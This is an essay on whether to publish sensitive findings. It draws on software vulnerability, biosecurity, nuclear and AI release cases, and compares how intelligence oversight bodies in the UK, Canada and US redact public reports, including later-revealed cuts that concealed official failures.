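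Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reported thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. Bilge and Dumitras found the same pattern over a longer period.

Very few of these attempts seem to have worked. By October 26, nobody had publicly reported a real victim, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement that an attack on a European government agency involved the flaws. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked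 to China had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network connected to the US government. Nothing else published that week corroborates this report.

TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) blames leaks and a broken embargo for turning a routine patch into an emergency. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks the embargo largely held and probably prevented many break-ins. Whittaker's view fits the outcome better, since the leak came only a day before the planned release, after months of preparation with the biggest hosts. But Whittaker also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Knowing about the flaws was evidently not enough for most attackers to exploit them. The security firm Trail of Bits had built an exploit that it described as reliable on ordinary servers, but it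 kept the code private.

Secrecy had not made PHP safe, either. Auditors had found one of the flaws in 2024, when nobody knew how to use it to take over a server. The PHP security team could not agree on a fix, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls it imperative to update now, but the official patches cover only version 8.2 and later. Attackers now know what to look for, and anyone running an older version is exposed until they move to a patched one.

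### When publication favours defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, argues that software flaws are unusually good things to publish. How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a Goldilocks zone. Working code widens that zone to include people with very little skill, while a bare scientific insight mainly helps people who were already nearly capable of misuse.

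Publication helps defenders only if a defence exists, enough people work on it, and it can reach everyone at risk. Software usually meets these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Locks do not meet them. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Some viruses have no vaccine, and knowledge of nuclear weapons is of almost no use for defence, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a bunker.

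In 2020, many AI researchers defended openness with arguments borrowed from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing that year, thought this was a mistake because AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which no software patch can fix. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They also rejected the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and said researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

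The argument is persuasive for research that gives people a new ability. It applies less well to safety reviews, because the framework deliberately covers only the security benefits of publication, and the main benefit of a safety review is that the public can judge the developer. A review also mixes several kinds of knowledge, from server flaws that one company can fix centrally to routes to a pathogen, which are closer to the centrifuge example. The PHP case suggests that Shevlane and Dafoe were somewhat optimistic about software, since a patch doesn't protect a site until its owner installs it.

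### The bird flu papers

Biology's largest dispute over publication came in 2011 and 2012. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 seldom infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers.

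In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never asked for such a cut before. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, the members unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The papers appeared that spring and summer.

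The board's experts reversed their advice within about four months, though the experiments were much the same. The revised papers had made the danger look smaller. Fouchier now made clear that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. The board had also heard more about how the mutations could help laboratories watch for dangerous strains in nature. And the government had no working system for giving the withheld details to the scientists and health officials who needed them while keeping them from everyone else.

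In the 14 years since, nobody has publicly traced an attack or an outbreak to either paper. This is limited evidence for openness, because few people have the skill and equipment to repeat such work, fewer want to cause an epidemic, and a state that used the papers in a secret weapons programme would not announce it. Even with a risk of one in a thousand per year, 14 years would most likely have passed without an incident, and that risk would still be too high because it could lead to a pandemic. The cuts would not have kept the work completely secret either, since Fouchier had already described the results at a conference and reviewers had read the manuscripts.

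### A hydrogen bomb article and an interrogation report

The argument over secrecy made the H5N1 papers famous. The US government had produced the same effect more dramatically in 1979. Howard Morland, an activist against nuclear weapons, had figured out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works and written an article about it for the magazine *The Progressive*. He drew mainly on easily available sources, including encyclopedia illustrations, and on conversations with weapons scientists. The Department of Energy learned of the draft and went to court, and in March a federal judge blocked publication.

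Some of the supposedly secret information turned out to be in a students' encyclopedia. Other amateurs began working out the design themselves, and in September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by one of them, Charles Hansen. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article.

When the department went to court, it broke its usual practice of not commenting on published guesses about weapons. Readers took the lawsuit as a sign that Morland was at least partly right, which they could not have known from the article alone. No public evidence connects a later bomb programme to the article, and a country that wants a hydrogen bomb needs scarce materials and years of engineering far more than it needs an outline. Publication probably did little harm, and the attempt to suppress the article probably added to it.

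Officials have also predicted a different kind of harm, in which a report angers people into violence. In December 2014 the US Senate's intelligence committee was about to release a summary of its report on the CIA's treatment of prisoners. Secretary of State John Kerry called the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, to raise concerns about the timing. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, predicted on television that the release would cause violence and deaths, citing warnings from US intelligence and foreign governments. The Pentagon put forces abroad on alert.

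The committee published on December 9. Foreign governments and newspapers condemned the CIA, but the wave of violence did not come, and nobody has publicly traced an attack on Americans to the release. The extra security may have helped. People abroad had also known about much of the abuse for years, so the summary may have angered them less than officials feared. Slower effects, such as easier recruiting by armed groups, are nearly impossible to measure.

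The forecast may therefore have been reasonable, but it is a poor basis for secrecy. A report that provokes anger doesn't give anyone a new ability to cause harm. Its danger comes from how bad the conduct was, so by this reasoning an agency that had behaved worse would have a stronger claim to secrecy.

### What AI research can add

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model in stages instead. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the largest version and published theirs to show that the delay was futile. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because people had few reliable ways to detect machine-written text. The case also concerns the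 release of a model rather than a safety review.

Measuring the effect of a published safety review would be harder, because a researcher would have to tell whether an attacker learned something from the review or from the model itself. Developers could probably do this for jailbreaks, because they have logs of what users type. They could count attempts resembling a published method before and after its publication, much as Cloudflare counted attacks on PHP. They would have no such record of someone who read a threat model and then worked offline.

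The best experiment on a nearby question is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. They registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards.

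About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering people or doubling their success. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

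The trial's main lesson for publishing test results is that scores can overstate how much a model helps people in practice. Models of that period outscored experts on written biology tests but did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. A worried citizen or would-be attacker who saw only the published scores could have expected much more. This gap makes it a little less likely that the scores of the time gave attackers useful guidance.

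But the trial compared people with and without access to a model, and none of them read a safety review. It therefore cannot show whether a published result would lead someone to a better model or a promising line of attack. It also did not include trained biologists, who are more likely to be skilled enough to use advanced material but still benefit from it. The models are well over a year old, and newer ones may help novices more.

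Anthropic published much more deliberately on November 30, 2026, when it released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. One of its internal models had found the results. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack that uses a quantum algorithm to solve certain lattice problems far faster than earlier methods. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), judged in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects others to improve the attack but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new codes. The US standards agency NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

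This attack was a good candidate for publication by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria. It requires a powerful quantum computer, which no attacker is known to have, while cryptographers can start work on stronger designs immediately. No misuse has been reported in the few days since publication, but that is very weak evidence that publishing was the right decision.

That same week, US officials urged a faster switch to the new codes because of other discoveries, which concern cryptography already in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work. Their details remain unpublished. An attacker might be able to use them on today's systems, and organisations can begin replacing those systems without knowing how the attack works.

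## How intelligence oversight bodies write a public version

Intelligence agencies cannot measure the harm from a disclosure much better than AI developers can, so their oversight bodies rely on rules for who may ask for material to be cut, what harm they must show, and who decides disputes.

Intelligence oversight bodies vary a good deal in their rules and make-up. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members drawn from both houses of Parliament. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is a small group of appointed members with a professional staff. The US has both a Senate intelligence committee and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-seat agency in the executive branch that examines counterterrorism programmes.

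| Body | Who asks for cuts | Legal ground | Who has the last word | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC (UK) | The intelligence agencies, then the prime minister | Harm to the agencies' continued work | The prime minister | Asterisks where text is missing |
| NSIRA (Canada) | The departments under review | Injury to national security, defence or international relations, or legal privilege | NSIRA, after consulting the heads of those departments | Marked gaps, or summaries in brackets |
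| PCLOB (US) | The agencies, when they check the draft for secrets | Classification | The executive branch | A text written without secrets, sometimes with a classified annex |
| Senate committee (US) | The executive branch, and finally the president in person | A threat to the national interest so grave that it outweighs the public interest | The full Senate | Usually a text with blacked-out passages |

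### The British committee and its asterisks

The ISC takes secret evidence in private and drafts its own reports. According to *The Intelligence and Security Committee*, a guide from the think tank Institute for Government, the agencies first check the draft for factual errors. They then request redactions, for example where a passage would reveal a source, a method or a target, and the committee accepts or rejects each request. If it rejects one, the head of the agency can appear before the committee to argue that publication would do serious damage.

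Handling corrections and cuts in separate rounds is sensible, because an agency that disputes a finding has to show that it is wrong, and will find it harder to have the finding removed later as a secret. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014), agencies requesting cuts in the second round must show clearly how a passage would do damage, and the committee tries to remove as little text as possible. Outsiders cannot check the committee's account of its own practice, because they never learn which requests it refused.

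The finished report then goes to the prime minister. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the committee must leave out anything that the prime minister, after consulting it, considers prejudicial to the agencies' continued work. Embarrassment alone does not meet that test, but the test is broad enough that an agency could argue that a damaging story would put off recruits or foreign partners. The act gives the committee no appeal, so the two sides negotiate, and the committee's main leverage is that a long dispute may become public.

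The act also requires each report to state whether the prime minister excluded anything. A simple yes would be enough, but the committee chooses to mark cuts with asterisks because it thinks Parliament and the public should be able to see where text is missing. The rest of the public version has the same wording as the full one, which rules out softening a harsh paragraph without showing that it was changed. However, readers can't tell from the asterisks whether a cut removed the name of a town or the main evidence for a conclusion.

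The committee sends most of its special reports to the prime minister in full and to Parliament with redactions, but it also writes some confidential reports that only the prime minister receives.

By convention, the committee asks the prime minister to respond within ten days, but nothing in the act enforces this. The committee began an inquiry into Russian interference in British politics in 2017, and its report was due in March 2019. It came out in July 2020, after a general election and under a new committee. The Institute for Government thinks the report was delayed because of its conclusions, not to protect secrets. A prime minister who delays a report doesn't have to defend any redactions, and people may vote before they can read it.

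### When the committee overruled the prime minister's claim to decide

In 2026 Parliament gave the ISC a stronger role in one case. On February 4 the House of Commons demanded government papers about Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington, including those on his vetting and appointment. It used a humble address, a formal request to the monarch that ministers treat as binding. Under a compromise, the government would publish most of the papers and refer to the ISC any whose publication it considered harmful to national security or international relations.

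The government and the committee then disagreed about who would have the final say on the referred papers. The committee argued that Parliament had meant it to be the arbiter and that the arrangement would lose its integrity if ministers could overrule it. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2026) of February 26, officials conceded in writing that day that neither the prime minister nor anyone else in government could reverse a committee decision to publish.

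The prime minister decides what to cut from the Intelligence and Security Committee's own reports, but for the Mandelson papers, the people who wanted a cut had to persuade an outside body that could read the passage and had not written it. Such a body can also side with the government. In the committee's *Press Notice* (2026) of March 11, its chair, Lord Beamish, reported that the committee had considered one document with one proposed redaction and upheld the redaction.

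The government published papers in March and June. On November 5 Little (2026), the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, wrote to Beamish that the police had cleared more papers and that she expected Parliament to receive them before Christmas. Her officials would first check whether any had to be redacted and therefore referred to the ISC. Other papers remain unpublished because the police think publishing them could prejudice an investigation.

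The arrangement still leaves the government a lot of control. Officials decide which papers fall within the request and which of those the committee sees, so the committee can overrule a redaction but may not notice that a document is missing. The new power covers only these papers. The 2013 act has not changed, so the prime minister can still remove material from the committee's next report.

### Canada's summaries in brackets

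NSIRA, which Canada created in 2019, can examine any national security activity of the federal government and see nearly all relevant documents, apart from cabinet secrets. Its full reports go to the responsible ministers. It also sends an annual report to the prime minister, who must present it to Parliament within 15 sitting days. It publishes edited versions of individual reviews on its own initiative.

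Before it publishes, NSIRA consults the heads of the departments concerned to make sure the text contains nothing that would injure national security, defence or international relations. It must also leave out information covered by legal privilege, such as a lawyer's confidential advice to an agency, even if publishing it would not be dangerous. That advice can matter a great deal to readers because it may show whether officials knew that what they were doing was probably illegal.

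Where a simple deletion would make a passage hard to follow, NSIRA replaces the secret material with a summary in square brackets. Suppose, as an invented example, that the full version reads, "From March to August the service copied the messages of 14 people in Ruritania from a hotel's network, without the minister's approval." With asterisks, the public version might read, "From *** to *** the service *** without the minister's approval." With a summary, it might read, "[For several months the service collected messages from a number of people abroad] without the minister's approval." Both public versions hide the country, the method and the targets, but only the summary lets a reader judge how serious the lapse was.

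A bracketed summary can be vague. "A number of people", for example, could mean three or three thousand. A department that cannot get a finding removed may still push for a blander description of it. Asterisks leave the remaining words as the reviewers first wrote them, but a summary is new text, and the reader has to trust that it fairly describes the original. The departments also have the extra work of checking the summary for secrets.

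The process is often slow, and a year or more can pass between a full report and its public version. It can go faster when politicians want the result. In March 2024, NSIRA gave the prime minister a special report on Chinese interference in Canadian politics, and Parliament had the public version before the end of May.

### Asking for facts instead of fighting cuts

By statute, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) must keep its reports unclassified as far as possible and put the rest in a classified annex. It cannot declassify anything itself, so when it thinks the public needs to know a classified fact, it asks the responsible agency to release it, then bases its report on what the agency releases.

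The board did this for its reports on Section 702, a US law that lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The agencies also collect the messages Americans send to those foreigners. After the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programme in 2013, public debate mixed accurate details with guesses. The board's July 2014 report explained how the agencies chose their targets, what they collected and who could search the results. Many of these facts were secret until the board asked the government to declassify them. It made further requests for its second report, in September 2023.

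A report made this way is much easier to read than one full of asterisks, because no part of the argument is missing. The requests are also specific, so an official has to consider each fact and give an answer, whereas an official who receives a general draft can strike out whatever looks risky. The board's members could also disagree in public. When they split three to two over the 2023 report, the minority published its own views, so readers could see which conclusions were disputed by people with the same access.

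The disadvantage is that readers can't tell when something has been left out, because the board writes around any fact an agency refuses to release. Asterisks mark omissions automatically, but an author who works this way needs to say separately whether anything important is missing.

PCLOB's method also depends on the board having enough members to act. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one. The board needs three for a quorum and cannot adopt a report of its own without it. Two of the removed members sued, and a federal judge ruled in their favour in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The president could therefore stop requests for declassification by dismissing the people who made them, without any agency having to refuse one.

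### A review written for publication

In 2015 the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) published a report on surveillance and regretted that it could not include examples of how well bulk interception worked. Bulk interception means collecting large volumes of communications, most of them from people who are not suspected of anything. The examples mattered because Parliament was about to decide whether to keep these powers, and the agencies' main argument for them was that they worked.

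The *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) largely filled this gap a year later. Its author, David Anderson, was a barrister and then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws. In May 2016 the home secretary asked him whether the agencies needed four powers: to intercept communications in bulk, to collect records of who contacted whom, to hack large numbers of devices, and to hold large sets of personal data. His small team had high security clearances and included a technical expert, a former police investigator and a barrister familiar with secret court hearings. The government published the review that August.

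Anderson wrote for the public from the start. His team studied about 60 cases in which the agencies said a bulk power had helped. They questioned the officials involved and read internal documents from the time. The review describes many of these cases in annexes. It leaves out names and techniques and keeps places and dates vague, but it explains what the threat was, what the data contributed and whether another method could have done the same job. The last point is the most useful, because a power can help an investigation without being necessary for it.

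Anderson concluded that the agencies had proved the need for three of the powers. He found a distinct but unproven case for bulk hacking, which the agencies had not yet used. He judged that the alternatives to bulk powers were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. A reader who disagrees with him can at least dispute the kinds of cases he relied on, which was hardly possible with the ISC's report.

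The examples are not a fair sample, because the agencies supplied them and had little reason to volunteer cases in which a bulk power produced nothing. Anderson could check whether a success had happened as described, but it was much harder for him to count the failures. Readers also have to trust him that each vague public description matches the secret file. His independence and the team's access make him fairly easy to trust, but readers could not tell if he had been misled.

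His question also suited this approach, because a reviewer can use disguised examples to answer whether a power works and whether an alternative would do. It is much harder to disguise the subject of an inquiry into whether one named official broke the law in one operation. AI safety reviews face the same limit when they describe a particular break-in, because the account needs dates, systems and decisions.

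### The Senate's power to publish

On paper, the US Senate's committee has the strongest position of any of these bodies, because it can publish classified information even if the president objects. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) sets out the procedure in Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee in 1976:

1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
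2. If the information is classified, came from the executive branch, and the executive wants it kept secret, the committee consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders. The Senate added this step in 2004.
3. The committee notifies the president and waits five days. If no objection arrives, it may publish.
4. To object, the president must do so personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest is grave enough to outweigh any public interest in disclosure.
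5. The committee, by majority vote, or the two leaders together may then refer the dispute to the full Senate. They don't have to, and they face no deadline.
6. The Senate meets in closed session on the fourth day after the referral. By the ninth day it votes in public, without debate and without revealing the information. It can release all or part of it, refuse, or send the matter back to the committee.

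Three features of this procedure would improve most other procedures. The president cannot delegate the objection to an official who has nothing to lose by making it. The president also has to address the public interest as well as the danger, whereas the British act mentions only harm to the agencies' work. Finally, no one can get their way by delaying once the dispute reaches the full Senate.

Senators have hardly used the provision. The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that the committee had never used it in almost 40 years, although some members complained that secrecy rules prevented them from warning the public about the mass collection of telephone records. A year later, Point of Order found that the full Senate had apparently never voted under it either. The committee negotiated the cuts to its report on the CIA's interrogation of prisoners with the executive branch instead of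 using the provision.

The resolution's drafters expected such votes to be rare because the two sides would usually settle. Point of Order counts three stages after the committee's first vote at which they could still reach a settlement. A power like this can therefore have some effect without being used, if an agency gives way to avoid a public fight. But an agency has little reason to expect a public fight after watching the committee hold back for decades. In an early assessment of the resolution, the CIA viewed the procedure favourably from the executive's standpoint.

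Senators also have practical reasons not to publish secrets. A committee that published one against the president's wishes might get less information afterwards, and its members would take the blame for any harm that followed. A majority of the committee has to accept those risks first, and a majority of the full Senate may have to accept them later, though most senators have not followed the subject.

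The House of Representatives has a similar rule. Its intelligence committee used it in 2018 to release a memo in which the Republican majority's staff criticised the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's election campaign. President Trump approved the release, so the case did not show what happens when a president objects.

### One sentence in 2012

Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, got some information released by a much more modest method. He knew from classified documents that the court supervising Section 702 had ruled against the government, while officials publicly cited that court's approvals as evidence that the programme was lawful. Wyden wrote a few sentences that he wanted to say in public and asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to clear them.

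In July 2012 the office agreed. Its most important disclosure was that "on at least one occasion" the court had found some collection under Section 702 unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. The office added that the government had since fixed the problem and the court had continued to approve the programme.

The sentence gave no date, technique, target or number of messages. It probably did not help terrorists or foreign spies, who would already have assumed that American agencies were trying to read their messages. But until then, a citizen might reasonably have believed that judges had found no constitutional fault with the programme. Readers now knew that at least one ruling had found otherwise and that there was a document to request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, requested the court's opinion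 and then sued for it, and the government released a redacted version in August 2013.

The sentence shows that a disclosure can be useful even when it leaves out a lot. "At least one occasion" could mean one or ten, and "some collection" could mean a handful of messages or a large part of the programme, so readers could not tell whether the court had caught a technical slip or a serious violation. The method works only if someone with access knows the secret, thinks the public should hear about it, and takes the trouble to draft a sentence that officials will accept.

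Five months later Congress renewed the law for five years. The Senate had voted down an amendment by Wyden that would have required a report on how the surveillance affected Americans' privacy.

### A narrower promise to the public

That vote led Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), to criticize the committee more broadly. *Intelligence Oversight Steps Back from Public Accountability* (Aftergood, 2013) compares the committee's statements of its aims over time. In 1977 the committee wrote that even secret activities must be "as accountable to the public as possible". In 1999 its leaders still wanted the public to have "as much information as possible about intelligence activities". By 2011 it promised as much information as possible about its "intelligence oversight activities", as far as national security allowed.

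Under the old wording, the committee would try to tell the public what the agencies did, but after this small change it could keep its promise by reporting that it had held some hearings.

A change of wording alone would be weak evidence, since committees often rewrite such passages without much thought, but Aftergood also pointed to the committee's behaviour. It held one public hearing in 2012, the fewest in at least 25 years, and had not invited a witness from outside government to an open hearing since 2007. Senators on a different committee deserved most of the credit when the government began routinely publishing the total intelligence budget in 2007.

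A congressional official told Aftergood that most of the committee's recent public hearings had been for nominees, and that no nominee had needed one in 2012. The official also said that the committee had put decades of old hearings and reports on its website, and that in 2010 it had secured a law requiring disclosure of the budget request for national intelligence. These points weaken the evidence from 2012 especially, but they explain less of the change over several decades. Aftergood declined to attribute that change to bad faith, which he called a lazy explanation in most cases.

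The committee's later reports gave Aftergood little reason to change his mind. FAS's *A Look Back at Congressional Oversight of Intelligence, 2011-2012* found that the next report repeated the narrower promise and recorded no conflict with any agency. The report also omitted that the government had not declassified opinions of the surveillance court, although the committee had been told in 2011 that it would. In 2015, as FAS noted, a new chair closed the annual hearing on threats to the United States, which the committee had held in public since 1994. Open hearings later resumed. The clearest evidence against Aftergood's trend is the interrogation report, whose summary the committee published despite strong resistance from the CIA.

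The dispute stems from a disagreement about what an oversight body is for. During the debate in December 2012, the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, rejected the demand for more disclosure, saying "We are the public," by which she meant that senators read the classified material on everyone's behalf. Her deputy, Saxby Chambliss, said much the same and argued that a public report on privacy was unnecessary if the committees did their job.

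A few people who can read everything may understand a programme better than millions who read a redacted summary, and they can change the law. A developer's board could make the same argument about an unredacted risk report. But the argument depends on the condition "if we do our job", which outsiders cannot check. Voters can dismiss a senator for poor oversight only if they hear about it, and here the senator largely decides whether they do.

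The argument also assumes that the people with access get what they ask for. Christopher Fox, the inspector general for the whole US intelligence community, told the House intelligence committee in June 2026 that they often do not (Fox 2026, *Statement for the Record*). The law entitles his office to any information it needs. According to Fox, agencies still invoke lengthy procedures when a delay suits them and can stretch an investigation of a few weeks into months or years. Fox was asking Congress for stronger powers, so he had a reason to emphasise the obstruction, but his statement includes a specific example. In January 2026, while Fox's office was examining a complaint about another agency, one of its investigators asked that agency's own inspector general whether the office had any review of the matter. The office replied that it knew of no relevant documents, although its review had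 been under way for eight days.

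## What withheld passages turned out to contain

Outsiders learn what an agency cut from a public version only if a fuller text comes out later, which has happened with few documents. In the best-known cases, the agency had usually cut a genuine secret along with a nearby account of a failure.

### An accident report kept from a court

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber was testing secret electronic equipment over Georgia when an engine caught fire. The crash killed nine men, three of them civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the US government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

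The secretary of the Air Force refused to release the report. He wrote that the plane had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment, and that any information about "its operation or performance" would harm his department. The Air Force's chief lawyer added that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security. He offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members instead, about anything that was not classified. The trial judge then asked to read the report himself to see whether it contained secrets. The government refused that too, so the judge treated its negligence as established and awarded damages.

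In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court overturned the award without reading the report. The decision became the foundation of the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government keep evidence out of court. The widows settled for 75% of the original sum.

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned on the internet that the Air Force had declassified its old accident reports, and she ordered a copy of this one. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the papers mentioned secret electronic gear without giving details, and the rest described the negligence that caused the crash. The Air Force had not fitted the heat shields that its own technical orders required to protect against engine fires.

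The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005). Fraud on a court requires intentional deceit, and here the families had to show that the Air Force's sworn statements could not be read truthfully. The dispute was over the word "its" in the phrase "its operation or performance". The claim of secrecy fitted the report badly if "its" referred only to the electronic equipment, but it was true if "its" referred to the bomber, because the report described how a B-29 worked. The judges found the second reading more natural, and the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s.

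The Reporters Committee calls the Air Force's statements false. The court did not accept that, but it also did not decide that the report had contained a secret worth protecting. A footnote lists two details that might have been sensitive, the name of the electronics squadron and the mission's need for an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. Aldisert thought judges would have to defer to the government about such details, since nobody can now tell which trivial detail would have interested a Soviet spy. Even if all these details deserved protection, an editor could have removed them and left the account of the engine fire.

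### Information from an ally

A government may also withhold information because another government supplied it. In April 2002, Pakistan arrested Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, and handed him over to the United States, which later held him at Guantánamo Bay. He asked the High Court in London for British documents that might show he had confessed under torture. The judges ruled largely in his favour in August 2008, but at the foreign secretary's request they left seven short sub-paragraphs out of the published judgment.

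The British government cited the control principle, under which a country that receives intelligence does not release it without the sender's consent. It argued that the United States might otherwise share less intelligence, and that British people could die as a result. On February 10, 2010, the Court of Appeal ordered publication, and the Foreign Office released the text the same day.

The sub-paragraphs in the Court of Appeal's *R (Mohamed) v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2010) summarise what American officials had told MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Interrogators had deliberately deprived Mohamed of sleep, shackled him during interviews and played on his fear of disappearing. (The text dates the interviews to before May 17, 2001, evidently a slip for 2002.) He was in such distress that his guards watched him for self-harm. The High Court had concluded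 that anyone at MI5 who read these reports would have understood how he was being treated. The passages named no informant and described no plot or technical method.

The withheld passages also contradicted what MI5 had told its overseers. In 2005 it had assured Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that it knew of no ill-treatment of detainees its officers had interviewed in American custody. In his draft judgment, the appeal judge Lord Neuberger criticised MI5 for a lack of frankness. The government's barrister privately wrote to the court to object, and Neuberger softened the criticism. After the other parties learned of the letter and protested, the Court of Appeal restored much of the criticism in a further judgment on February 26, in circumstances it called "highly unusual".

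The control principle was a genuine concern, and the appeal judges accepted its importance. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed, judges rule* (2010), the government attributed its defeat to disclosures already made in an American court. Without those disclosures, the British judges might have ruled differently. Ministers later argued that allies had become more careful about sharing intelligence, and used this to justify expanding closed hearings in the Justice and Security Act 2013. Outsiders cannot check how much intelligence Britain lost, if any.

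Canada had a similar dispute a few years earlier. In September 2002 US officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, at a New York airport. They flew him to Jordan, and he was then taken to Syria, where jailers tortured him. A public inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor reported in September 2006 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had given the Americans inaccurate information about him.

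O'Connor had already moved everything he thought dangerous into a confidential report. The Tyee (2006) reported that the government then made 53 more cuts to the public one. The disputed text came to about 1,500 words, according to a digest by the Federal Court of Canada. The government argued that releasing it would injure international relations, national defence or national security.

In *Canada (Attorney General) v. Canada (Commission of Inquiry)*, the judge, Noël (2007), asked whether each passage was relevant, whether releasing it would cause injury, and, if so, whether the public interest in release outweighed the injury. He gave some weight to O'Connor's view that the passages mattered. Some stayed secret, and the inquiry published the others that August in an addendum to the Arar Commission's *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2007).

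The withheld passages revealed that Canadian intelligence officials had suspected the United States would send Arar to a country where he could be tortured, as JURIST's *Canada security service thought US would deport Arar for torture* (2007) reported. Jack Hooper, a senior official at the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), had written in a memo that the Americans wanted Arar in Jordan, "where they can have their way with him". Hooper apparently wrote this two days after the Americans had flown Arar out, so the memo is better evidence of what CSIS suspected than of a missed chance to save him. Other passages showed that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had not warned a judge about Syria's human rights record when applying for a warrant using a statement from another man held there.

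The cuts had changed how blame appeared to be divided between the RCMP and CSIS. According to a press report reposted by Solidarity Across Borders (2007), the censored version seemed to put most of it on the RCMP, while CSIS escaped "virtually unscathed". Only 1,500 words were missing from the three-volume report, but their absence would have led a careful reader to the wrong conclusion about which agency needed reform.

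### The CIA's interrogations

The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, completed a review of the agency's detention and interrogation programme in May 2004. The American Civil Liberties Union sued for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. In May 2008 the CIA released one with nearly all of the text blacked out, saying the contents were classified and would reveal intelligence sources and methods. President Obama's administration published the Justice Department's legal opinions on the interrogation techniques in April 2009, and that August the CIA released the review again with far fewer cuts.

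The second release showed how far interrogators had gone beyond what the lawyers had approved. One officer had threatened a shackled prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, with an unloaded pistol and a running power drill. Interrogators had staged a mock execution. According to one account in the review, interrogators told Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, that they would kill his children if anything else happened in the United States. The Justice Department had approved waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face, but the CIA used much more water than it had led the department to expect. It waterboarded Mohammed 183 times in one month.

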